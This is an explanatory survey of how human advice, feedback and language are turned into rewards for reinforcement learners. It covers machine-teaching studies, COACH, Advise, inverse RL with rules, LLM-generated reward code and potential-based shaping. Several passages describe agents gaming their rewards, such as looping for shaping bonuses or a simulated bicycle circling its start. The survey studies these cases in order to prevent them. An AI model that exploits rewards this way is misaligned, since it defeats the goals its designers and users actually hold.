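If people teach with a particular kind of learner in mind, they should have most success with learners of that kind. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 791 recruits. A simulated dog started on the tile next to its door, at the end of a row of four, and had to learn to walk towards the door from every tile. The teacher therefore had to get the dog to walk away from the door to the far end first, and then teach it to walk back.

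An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's discount factor. Participants had 40 steps per dog but often failed. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the experiment. In one, participants could preview how their feedback would change the dog's preferences, but this did not significantly change the success rate.

| Learner | Dogs taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
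| Maximises reward, γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| Maximises reward, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Maximises reward, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Adds up the feedback for each action separately | 30–33% |
| Averages the feedback for each action separately | 26–27% |

The results for the reward-maximising learners fit Knox and Stone's findings, since people were best at teaching the ones that looked least far ahead. The learners in the last two rows treat feedback as a signal about whether an action is correct. People taught them only about as well as the reward-maximising learners with longer horizons, which is harder to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' work.

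The difference probably comes from how the learners weigh old feedback. Chuang and colleagues show that this is the only way the averaging learner, which also has γ = 0, differs from the learner in the first row. The first-row learner gives 90% of the weight to the latest feedback on an action, while the averaging learner gives the tenth piece of feedback only 10%, so a lesson is much easier to reverse with the first-row learner. Most teaching doesn't require such a reversal, so people may do better with the averaging learner on other tasks. But an advisor who changes their mind or corrects an earlier mistake would have the same difficulty with it.

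### Praise compared with the agent's usual behaviour

An advisor may praise a clumsy agent for a step that would earn no comment from a skilled one. If so, the feedback depends on what the agent was doing at the time as well as on the step. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues built a learning method called COACH on this idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage function:

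A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent behaves as usual. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then behaves as usual. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive for an action better than the agent's usual choice and negative for a worse one.

In the grid from the first section, where each move has a reward of −1, an agent that usually needs ten moves to reach the goal has V = −10 without discounting. If it takes a step that brings the total down to seven moves, the advantage of that step is −7 − (−10) = 3. Once the agent always takes this step, V is −7 and the advantage is 0, so the step no longer deserves special praise even though it is still correct.

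COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly. In the actor–critic methods that Najar and Chetouani describe, the learner calculates whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. COACH replaces that calculation with the advisor's feedback. When the advisor stops commenting, the policy stays as it is, whereas TAMER would learn to predict less praise for the correct action, and might eventually choose another action for which it still predicts more praise because of early feedback.

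If people really gave advantages as feedback, positive circuits would be much less of a problem. When each action has a certain outcome, the advantage can also be written as

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the true reward and s′ is the next state. This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, an extra term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that cannot change which policy is best. In the grid, the V terms cancel around any loop and leave only the cost of the moves, so a loop of six steps adds up to −6. This holds only as long as the agent's usual behaviour stays the same. During training it changes, and a learner that adds up old and new feedback would be mixing different comparisons.

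Two more experiments by Ho and colleagues suggest this account is partly right. Participants taught a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback they gave. In the longer experiment, with 41 people, the dog walked perfectly for seven days in a row, and the rewards for correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day. The next day, the dog took the six-step loop, which earned an average total of +0.19, not significantly different from zero. In the shorter experiment, the same loop earned +0.67 after only two perfect days.

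However, the rewards for correct steps were still about 0.4 on the last of those days, when a true advantage would have been close to zero. People seem to praise the agent less as it improves, without stopping altogether. Ho and colleagues also point out that other loops may still have had a positive total.

Interpreting feedback as an advantage preserves the advisor's sense of whether the agent is improving, but it makes old feedback hard to reuse, because a "good" from the first day means little without a record of how the agent behaved then. COACH also learns only a policy, so the agent has no reward function to use in planning a new route when the old one is blocked.

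### Keeping advice out of the reward

Feedback can also guide an agent that already has a reward function from another source. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, leave that reward function alone and use the advisor's labels as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each state has exactly one best action and that each label is correct with probability C. The probability that action a is the best is then proportional to

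C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

where Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose there are two actions, C is 0.8, and the first action has a net total of two "right" labels while the second has none. The first gets 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability that the first is best is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

With four actions, three of them unlabelled, it would be 0.64/0.76, or about 0.84. With C at 0.5, the labels would have no effect.

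The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates from the reward function and rescales the result. If its experience so far gives the first of two actions a 30% chance of being best, the labels raise this to about 87%. With enough contrary experience, the agent can still go against the advisor.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated advisor in small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with three methods that turn the advisor's labels into numerical values, including one that adds them to the reward. A score of 0 meant a method did no better than learning without advice. When the advisor labeled every action without mistakes, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the labels to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11.

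When the advisor commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise was still the best in Frogger, scoring 0.22 against 0.05 for the added reward. But in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 against 0.17 for the added reward. The researchers also had to reduce the added reward in Frogger to a hundredth of its Pac-Man value, because imperfect feedback could send the agent into endless loops. In Pac-Man, the ghost chased the agent out of these loops.

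These tests used a simulated advisor that followed the formula's assumptions. It had access to the best action in every state, and where several actions were equally good, the researchers added a small penalty to all but one. The 16 participants who praised any step onto the path would break these assumptions. Advise would treat their praise as evidence that a backward step was the best action, and further praise would strengthen that evidence.

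In a new situation, an Advise agent can still use its original reward function to find another route. But it carries over nothing about the advisor's goal, because the labels apply only to the states where the advisor gave them. If the advisor cares about something the reward function leaves out, the agent will take that into account only in the labeled states.

### Advisors who are unsure

Advise uses one number, C, for the reliability of all the labels. But an advisor may know one part of a task well and be guessing about another. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, represent each piece of advice as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. To turn an opinion into a probability, they use

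P = b + a × u

where a is the probability without any advice. For an agent with four possible moves, a is 0.25. An advisor who knows nothing has u = 1, which gives P = 0.25 and leaves the agent where it started. An advisor who is certain that a move is bad has d = 1 and P = 0.

The example is a frozen lake of 16 squares, where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Before training, the advisor rates some of the squares from −2 to 2. The advisor stands in one corner, and the uncertainty of a rating grows with the square's distance from that corner. A rating of −2 for a hole three squares away has an uncertainty of 0.5 and lowers the probability of moving there from 0.25 to 0.125. The same rating for a hole five squares away lowers it only to about 0.21. The method then combines these opinions with the agent's policy.

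The advisor doesn't have to put a number on their own doubt, which most people would find difficult. But the uncertainty then comes from a formula the designer chose, and an advisor who knows the far corner well would have too little influence there.

The conversion can also change what a rating means. The method splits the part of an opinion that is not uncertain between belief and disbelief, and a rating of 0, the middle of the scale, splits it equally. If the advisor is certain, b is 0.5 and so P is 0.5, twice the probability without advice. An advisor who meant "neither good nor bad" would therefore have recommended the square, at least before the method combines the opinion with the policy.

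Dagenais and David report that advice from both simulated and human advisors improved learning even when it was uncertain. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), they apply the method to software engineering, where an agent looks for a long sequence of changes that turns one software model into another, and again report a substantial improvement from uncertain advice. They argue that an early guess can help more than confident advice that arrives late, because agents make most of their serious mistakes at the beginning of training.

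When an advisor rates a square, the agent learns something about every move that leads there, so the advisor can give less advice than if they labeled each action. But each rating applies to a particular square. If the holes move, the old ratings steer the agent away from ice that is now safe, and the advisor has to rate the lake again.

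## How do rules and words become a reward function?

People usually teach with general rules rather than by rating one square at a time. "Don't turn left at a red light" covers every junction in a city, including ones the advisor has never seen. But a reward function needs numbers, and this rule contains none. An agent that has to weigh turning left at a red light against being late needs to know how bad each one is. If the advisor doesn't give those amounts, the learning method sets them.

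### Rules as constraints on demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations by looking for rewards that would make the demonstrator's actions the best available. Many reward functions usually fit, including one that is zero everywhere. Demonstrators also make mistakes. A careful demonstrator never visits the dangerous places, so the learner gets no evidence about those places.

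Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, let an expert fill these gaps with rules. For a given state, the expert names some actions to prefer and some to avoid. Each pair becomes a constraint:

Q(s, preferred action) − Q(s, avoided action) ≥ ζ + δ

Q is the expected return from taking the action and then behaving as the demonstrator does. The expert can set δ, a minimum margin, higher for stricter rules. The learner tries to make ζ, the gap beyond that margin, as large as possible. It chooses the rewards that maximise

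−(sum of the absolute rewards) + λₜ × (gaps in the demonstrations) + λₐ × (gaps in the advice)

while keeping every reward between −r_max and r_max. The first term keeps most rewards at zero. The gaps in the demonstrations compare what the demonstrator did with the alternatives, and the two λ values determine how much the demonstrations and the advice each count. Experts can also compare states instead of actions, either by the expected return from each state or by its immediate reward.

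In one example, an agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid from the bottom left to the top right, moving north, east or north-east. The demonstrator moved at random, so the demonstrations alone gave a reward of zero everywhere. Nine rules, each giving north-east as the preferred move on one square of the diagonal, were enough to produce a reasonable reward function.

Another version of the example shows that a reward function can satisfy the advice perfectly and still be a bad one. The expert required the immediate reward to rise by at least 15% of r_max with each square along the diagonal. The learned rewards did so, but they started from the lowest possible value, so several squares on the best route had negative rewards. An agent would step off the diagonal to avoid them and take longer to arrive. The expert had ranked the diagonal squares correctly but had not compared them with the squares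 on either side.

Advice improved the agents in all four simulated tasks that Kunapuli and colleagues tried. In a small grid with pits, agents that learned from demonstrations alone reached the goal at most half the time. Two pieces of advice, which amounted to "the goal is best" and "the pits are worst", led to nearly optimal behaviour after few demonstrations. Advice was especially useful in states the demonstrator never visited. Leaving out 10% of the states from the expert's lists did less damage than getting 10% wrong, because good demonstrations can make up for a missing rule more easily than a false one.

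Since δ was zero in all four tasks, the expert's rules specified only an order. The sizes of the gaps came from the optimisation, which depends on r_max and the λ values. The finished reward function therefore implies an exact trade-off between, say, a longer route and the risk of a pit, although the expert never specified one.

The definition of Q also affects what a rule means. The learner interprets "prefer north-east" to mean that going north-east and then acting like the demonstrator is better than the alternatives. If the demonstrator is poor, a good action may not lead to a good outcome, but the learner still has to find rewards that make the rule true.

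### Letting the learner ask

Experts don't know what the learner is missing, so they may spend time on rules that the demonstrations already make obvious. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016), the learner chooses the questions. It groups states in which the demonstrator behaved similarly and asks about the group where it is least certain. The learner is uncertain about a state if the demonstrator's actions there varied a lot, or if the policy learned so far gives no action a clearly higher probability than the others.

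In their example, a learner could ask what to do at a yellow light at Seventh Avenue and Broadway, but it would do better to ask about yellow lights in general. The expert might tell it to prefer braking and avoid accelerating, and leave out steering because the driver may be about to turn right.

Asking about groups of states took fewer questions than asking about single states in three simulated tasks, and the answers also helped a real drone follow a route even though 40% of its demonstrated actions were wrong. But each answer applies to the whole group. In the simulated traffic-light task, only about 70% of states shared a best action with most of their group, compared with over 90% in the other two simulations, so an answer that was right for a typical state would have been wrong for many others. The expert in these experiments always gave the advice that was correct for the most states.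 A person might well say "it depends", which the method cannot record.

### Praise, instructions and descriptions

Both of these methods require the expert to fill in lists. People who can say whatever they like mix several kinds of advice. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) found this in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, when they had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player steered a robot for eight seconds at a time to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The other could see each shape's value and sent chat messages between rounds.

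Of the 1,040 rounds, 63% contained evaluative messages, 34% descriptive ones and 6% imperative ones, and some contained more than one kind. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. Imperative messages were probably rare because naming the best set of objects takes longer than describing what makes an object good.

To turn a message into rewards, the learner extracts a sentiment ζ, which is positive or negative, and a list f of the features that the message is about. It assumes that

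ζ ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each w is the reward for one feature, and it updates its estimates of the rewards with Bayes' rule. The three kinds of message differ in how they determine f:

| Kind of message | Example | What the sentiment applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | Everything the robot just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner |
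| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow objects anywhere |

Suppose the robot collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Good job". The learner's equation is then

0.75 × w(pink square) + 0.25 × w(yellow circle) ≈ ζ

If the learner knew nothing before, it raises its estimates for both pink squares and yellow circles, but raises the one for pink squares three times as much. If yellow circles actually lose points, the teacher will have to correct that estimate later. Saying "Pink squares are good" would have avoided the problem.

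The size of ζ comes from software that scores the tone of social media posts. It scored "Keep it up excellent" as +17 and "Not a good move" as −10. An enthusiastic teacher and a reserved one could therefore teach different rewards for the same shapes.

Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" learner that makes two assumptions about what people leave out. If a teacher writes only "pink circles", the learner treats this as a recommendation. It also lowers its estimates for any feature that a message doesn't mention. They trained a third learner, a neural network, on the recorded games to predict the rewards directly. They recruited 148 more people to teach the three learners.

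| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had a slight advantage because they could see their score after each round, but two simple assumptions about unspoken meaning still closed most of the gap between the literal learner and them. The pragmatic learner also did best with descriptions. When given only one kind of message from the recorded games, it scored 58 with descriptions, 50 with evaluations and 32 with instructions.

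Treating silence as disapproval works in a game where the teacher mainly needs to point out the best shapes. It would be a poor assumption for a household robot, because someone who asks for a tidy kitchen is unlikely to mention the cat, and the robot would wrongly infer that they disapprove of it.

The literal and pragmatic learners also depended on lists the researchers had written in advance of words for colours, shapes and corners. The teacher's messages could change how much each feature was worth, but could not introduce new features.

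### Language models that write reward code

Given a description of the task and a simulator's variables, a large language model can write the whole reward function as a program without such lists, choosing both the features and their weights. *Text2Reward*, *Eureka* and *Language to Rewards* introduced versions of this idea in 2023. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), Text2Reward used human feedback to refine its code, while Eureka trained agents on the programs it generated and used training statistics to revise them.

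*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that plain-language descriptions can replace hand-made reward functions. It gives the example "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" and claims that this sentence expresses more than any single number could. But the agent still trains on a single number at each step. The sentence doesn't specify how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision, so the model that writes the code has to set that tradeoff.

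Eureka also needs a score, such as the success rate, to choose between its candidate programs. Anything the advisor cares about that isn't in the score doesn't affect this choice. In *CRAFT*, Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested Eureka on a task where two robot arms had to lift a pot at least 10 centimetres without tilting it more than 30 degrees. Some of the resulting agents met this standard by twisting their arms around the pot, in positions that would be hard to reproduce on a real robot.

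CRAFT first uses a language model to divide the task into stages, such as reaching the handles, grasping them and lifting. For each stage, the model writes a reward function made of named components. A second model uses images and measurements of the trained agent to assess whether the agent has succeeded. If it hasn't, a model processes graphs of how each component changed during training and generates advice in ordinary language, which another model uses to revise the reward function.

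In one case, the arms failed to raise the pot 5 centimetres. The advice was that the `lift_reward` component was too weak compared with `balance_reward`. The revised code used the pot's height instead of the height squared, raised the lifting weight from 80 to 200 and lowered the balance weight from 2 to 1. The arms then lifted the pot.

These look like moderate changes, but the square makes a big difference. If the code multiplies each weight by the height in metres, then at 5 centimetres the lifting component was worth

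80 × 0.05² = 0.2

before the change and

200 × 0.05 = 10

after it. Lifting therefore became fifty times as valuable while balance became half as valuable. An advisor who cared about spilling the soup might have objected. The named components would at least have shown them where to look, but they would have needed to work through the formula to see how much had changed.

CRAFT's prompts also forbid negative rewards, so advice such as "never tilt the pot" has to become a bonus for keeping it level.

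Choi and colleagues ran each method five times and averaged the best three. CRAFT succeeded in 95% of attempts at lifting the pot, compared with 41% for Eureka. It also did better when two four-legged robots had to cooperate on a seesaw (59% against 15%), but not when they had to pass through a narrow gate (78% against 83%). These results show that advice in words can lead to useful changes in reward code. But the advice came from a model used to make the agent succeed, so the results don't show whether the same process would preserve a person's trade-offs.

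*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) replaces reward code with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares the camera's view with a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". A closer match gives a higher reward, with a deduction for looking like the starting position. In a test on images from successful attempts, the score rose from one stage of the task to the next 72% of the time and otherwise failed to rise despite real progress. The reward also has no separate components to inspect, and a sentence about the final state leaves out everything the advisor might want along the way.

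### Preferences that depend on what the agent is doing

Some preferences don't fit into an ordinary reward function, however well a model translates them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The user wants it to alternate between the two, and to keep away from a stool when on its way to pick up or put down an egg.

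An ordinary reward function depends on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last, the function can't reward alternating. Qian and colleagues therefore use two reward functions:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) rewards the choice of subtask o in state s, given the previous subtask o⁻. It can give a bonus for fetching an apple after an egg.
- r_L(s, o, a) rewards action a during subtask o. It can penalise going near the stool only while the robot is dealing with an egg.

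A language model writes both functions. Its prompt includes the task, the rough size of the existing task reward, parts of the simulator's code, the available subtasks and actions, and the user's preference. The model returns the preference as named reward components, which the system adds to the task reward.

Qian and colleagues generated 24 candidates for each condition and discarded those whose code didn't run or whose agents couldn't finish the task. The table shows how many of the remaining agents satisfied the preferences completely.

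| Task and preferences | Single reward function | Two reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver one type of supply before starting on another, and avoid hazards while carrying | 12.5% | 69% |
| Household: alternate apples and eggs, and avoid the stool | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen: chop vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

In the kitchen task, a single reward function can express the chopping order, but the language model has to work out from coordinates whether the agent is chopping an onion, and only one of the usable candidates got this right. With two reward functions, the model can refer to the subtask "chop onion" instead. A reward function may therefore be able to express a preference in principle but be too hard for a language model to write correctly.

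The comparison slightly favors the new method because its prompts separated preferences about which subtask to choose from preferences about how to carry it out, while the prompts for a single function combined them. Somebody has to separate those preferences before the method can use them. A designer could also solve the alternation problem by adding the last delivery to the state.

Thirty people watched videos of the rescue and kitchen agents and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the agents followed the written preferences. Agents with two reward functions averaged 4.8 for delivering one type of supply at a time and 4.5 for the chopping order, compared with 2.4 and 1.7 for agents with a single function. The raters compared behaviour with a text they were given, so the study tests how well the behaviour matches an advisor's words, but not how well those words match what the advisor wants.

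### Asking for the trade-offs

A designer can usually train an agent on reward code written by a language model and look for faults. If the agent controls insulin or lockdowns, training it to find faults may be slow or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore developed Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which produces a reward function without running an agent. A language model still chooses the features, but comparisons determine their weights.

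In the first stage, one copy of the model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task and drop any objective that the available data can't measure, however much the advisor cares about it. They then write a Python function, or feature, for each remaining objective. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. The model also estimates the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over an episode.

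In the second stage, EARS invents trajectories, each a list of feature totals drawn at random from the estimated ranges rather than a sequence of events. Someone then chooses between two of these lists. They differ in at most two features, which should make the choice easier.

Suppose the learner needs to know how many days of lockdown the advisor would accept to prevent one critical case. It can ask the advisor to choose between ten more days and one more case. If the advisor chooses the ten days, preventing a case must be worth more than ten days to them, and the next question might use twenty to narrow the range further.

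EARS does this for all the weights together. For imagined trajectories with feature totals Φ₁ and Φ₂, it calculates the smallest and largest values of

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

over all weights w that fit the answers so far. If both values are positive or both are negative, the learner already knows the answer. If one is positive and the other negative, the question is worth asking, and EARS picks the pair with the widest range. This is the version for answers without errors. For noisy answers, it trains several reward models and asks about the pair on which their predictions differ most.

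Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling automated cars on a highway. Each task had two known reward functions, representing the views of two advisors. A language model wrote two descriptions of each reward function. The "realistic" description listed goals, things to avoid and trade-offs in everyday language, as a careful person might. For the detailed description, the model had the reward function's code and could include specific exchange rates.

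A model then either wrote reward code directly from the description or used the description to answer EARS's questions. The scores are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients between the learned and known reward functions on 500 test trajectories, averaged over three runs.

| Known reward function | Realistic, direct code | Realistic, EARS | Detailed, direct code | Detailed, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
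| Insulin: health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lockdowns: critical cases, severity and stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Traffic: speed, distance and comfort | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The other lockdown reward function also penalises tightening the rules when infections are low. EARS scored 0.32 on it with the detailed description, better than direct code but still poor.

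The description in the first row was written with the code in view and included the trade-offs. The direct method still scored only 0.21 with it, about the same as with no description of the goals (0.16). When the model used the same description to answer questions, the score was 0.84.

One reason may be the wording of the insulin description, which includes "a very large negative penalty" if the patient dies. This penalty is 10 trillion in the known reward function, but a model might reasonably write 10,000. Under the known function, a patient whose blood sugar stays at 180, which is somewhat high, loses about 3.5 points per step, or about 20,000 points over an episode of 5,760 steps. With a death penalty of 10,000, an early death would therefore score higher than survival.

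Comparisons can prevent this mistake by establishing how large a "very large" penalty has to be. If the stand-in advisor always chooses survival, whatever the other totals, the learner has to make the penalty for death large enough to outweigh them.

In the table, EARS scored below direct code twice. The gap was tiny for speed alone with the detailed description (0.97 against 1.00), but large for speed, distance and comfort with the realistic one. The realistic description may partly explain the large gap, because it includes a warning against driving fast if this means following other cars too closely, while the known reward function gives following distance only a tenth of the weight it gives to speed. A model that matched the description would often differ from the known function.

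This can't be the whole explanation, because EARS still scored only 0.20 with the detailed description, which includes the correct weight. Another possible cause is that the known function gives zero after a collision, regardless of speed, distance and comfort. EARS adds up weighted features, so it can penalise a collision but can't remove the other terms.

The choice of features also matters. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the first stage and built imagined trajectories from the simulator's raw variables, the score for the insulin health reward fell from 0.74 to 0.44, and for the cost reward from 0.71 to 0.07. With so many irrelevant variables, the learner's questions tested differences that didn't matter. In these tests, the answers came from the known reward function instead of a description. To apply that function to imagined totals, the researchers fitted a substitute to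 its ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring, so these scores are probably somewhat too high.

No human advisors took part in these experiments. A language model wrote the descriptions, and either a language model or a formula made the comparisons. When the known reward function supplied the answers, EARS used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones, which would be a lot for a doctor to provide. Some of the imagined trajectories are also physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to make sense of them. A doctor choosing between two lists of totals for an impossible patient might not apply the same priorities as when treating a real one.

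## What happens when advice is added as an extra reward term?

Many tasks already have a reward function R that defines success, and the advisor only wants to help the agent achieve it. The simplest way to use such advice, called reward shaping, is to turn it into a second reward function F and train the agent on R + F. This can save a lot of training time, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal has to find that goal by luck. But the agent maximises the total reward, regardless of which term the reward comes from.

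### Paying for progress

Suppose a robot starts three steps from a goal worth 5, with γ = 0.95, and the advisor says that getting closer is good. A designer adds 1 to the reward for every step that brings the robot closer. Going straight to the goal then has a return of

1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95² × (1 + 5) ≈ 7.4

Stepping closer and back again forever earns the bonus on every second step:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

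The robot earns more reward by never reaching the goal. It can repeat a positive circuit, a loop of behavior that yields net positive reward. Knox and Stone found similar circuits, but here looping earns more even though the task has its own reward for finishing.

A smaller bonus would be harmless, but the limit depends on numbers the advisor has no reason to think about. In this example the limit is about 0.57 per step, because stepping back and forth yields the most reward right next to the goal. At γ = 0.99 the limit falls to about 0.10, and without discounting any bonus is too large.

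Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, as Klassen recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

Punishing each backward step with −1 almost removes the incentive to step back and forth. Doing so then earns 1 − 0.95 + 0.95² − … ≈ 0.5, far less than reaching the goal earns. The total isn't zero because each punishment comes one step after the bonus it should cancel, so it is discounted more. A robot that couldn't reach the goal would therefore pace rather than stand still, although the task itself doesn't reward pacing.

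### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping corrects for the discounting. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), higher for better states, and pays

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′. For "getting closer is good", Φ can be minus the distance to the goal. The robot's first step closer then earns 0.95 × (−2) + 3 = 1.1, and the step back earns 0.95 × (−3) + 2 = −0.85.

| Behaviour | Return from the task alone | With +1 per closer step | With the potential |
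|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| To and fro forever | 0 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The potential adds 3 to every row, so the order stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this always happens. The reason is visible in the shaping rewards for three steps:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

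Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the trajectory never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the trajectory ends, the designer makes that term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 3 here, whatever the robot does. Adding the same constant to every policy's return can't change which policy is best, or which ones are nearly best.

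Single steps can still earn shaping reward. For example, standing still three steps from the goal earns 0.15 each time. A loop may also earn some, but no more than any other behaviour from the same starting point. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes this correction to the common claim that a loop earns none.

It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end. Suppose there is a second exit, three steps away in the opposite direction and worth 6. It is the better choice for the task, by 5.4 to 4.5 after discounting. But this exit is six steps from the original goal, so the distance formula gives it a potential of −6. If the designer doesn't replace that value with zero, the robot loses 0.95³ × 6 ≈ 5.1 by leaving there, so it heads for the exit worth 5 instead.

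Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards for moving between states, apart from rescaling the task's own reward, can produce a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't be sure that such a change is safe.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ as its estimate of future return. The advice therefore acts as a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. This equivalence holds for learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks.

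The ideal first guess is the true expected return under the best policy. In the example with one goal, that would be 4.5, 4.75 and 5 at three, two and one steps from the goal. Every correct step would then earn 0 in total and every wrong step less than 0, so the robot would only need to look one step ahead. Minus the distance to the goal is a cruder guess, but it ranks the states correctly.

### Advice about actions

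A potential over states suits advice about where to be. People also say what to do, such as "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore gave potentials to pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The shaping rewards now add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. Otherwise, a potential of 1 for turning left would make turning left look worse by 1.

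Action potentials are also an awkward way to express what an advisor wants. Suppose the advisor recommends stepping forward on every square, and the designer sets Φ to 1 for all those steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that steps forward twice in a row gets an extra reward of 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 for the first step, so it is slightly penalized for following the advice. Without discounting, the extra reward is zero. The recommendation is present only in the Φ that the robot adds back when it chooses an action.

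In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way round this. The advisor simply states the reward that each action should earn, and the learner works backwards to a potential that pays it. It does this by learning the expected return from the advice with its sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). Once the learner has found Φ, the shaping term equals the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that if Φ started at zero, the method would also keep the guarantee that shaping doesn't change the best policy.

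In one test on a 20 × 20 grid, the goal was in the bottom right corner and the advice gave a reward of +1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse as training went on, because it found a loop that kept earning the reward. An agent that received the advice through a learned potential improved much faster than one without advice.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) showed that the guarantee doesn't hold. There was already reason to doubt it, because a shaping term that really adds +1 for every step closer should encourage the robot to step back and forth, just as a plain bonus does. The mistake is in the sum of the shaping rewards. When an agent chooses an action at time t, the shaping rewards still to come add up to −Φₜ(s, a), using the potential at that moment, not −Φ₀(s, a). Starting the potential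 at zero therefore removes the bias only from the agent's first choice. A changing potential that depends only on the state would do no harm, because −Φₜ(s) is the same for every action.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares, with a bad advisor who gave +1 for moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with extra exploration, but agents that added the current Φₜ back to their estimates did.

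The corrected method no longer helped, and agents with a good advisor learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Suppose a recommended action's potential was −0.2 when the agent received its shaping reward and has since fallen to −1. The shaping raised the agent's estimate for that action by 0.2, and the correction now lowers it by 1, so good advice makes the action look 0.8 worse.

Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task and Φ from the advice separately, and chooses the action with the highest

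Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ is subtracted because it still comes from the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no direct effect. PIES recovered from the bad advisor, and with good advice it sped up learning on the large grid and in a pole-balancing task.

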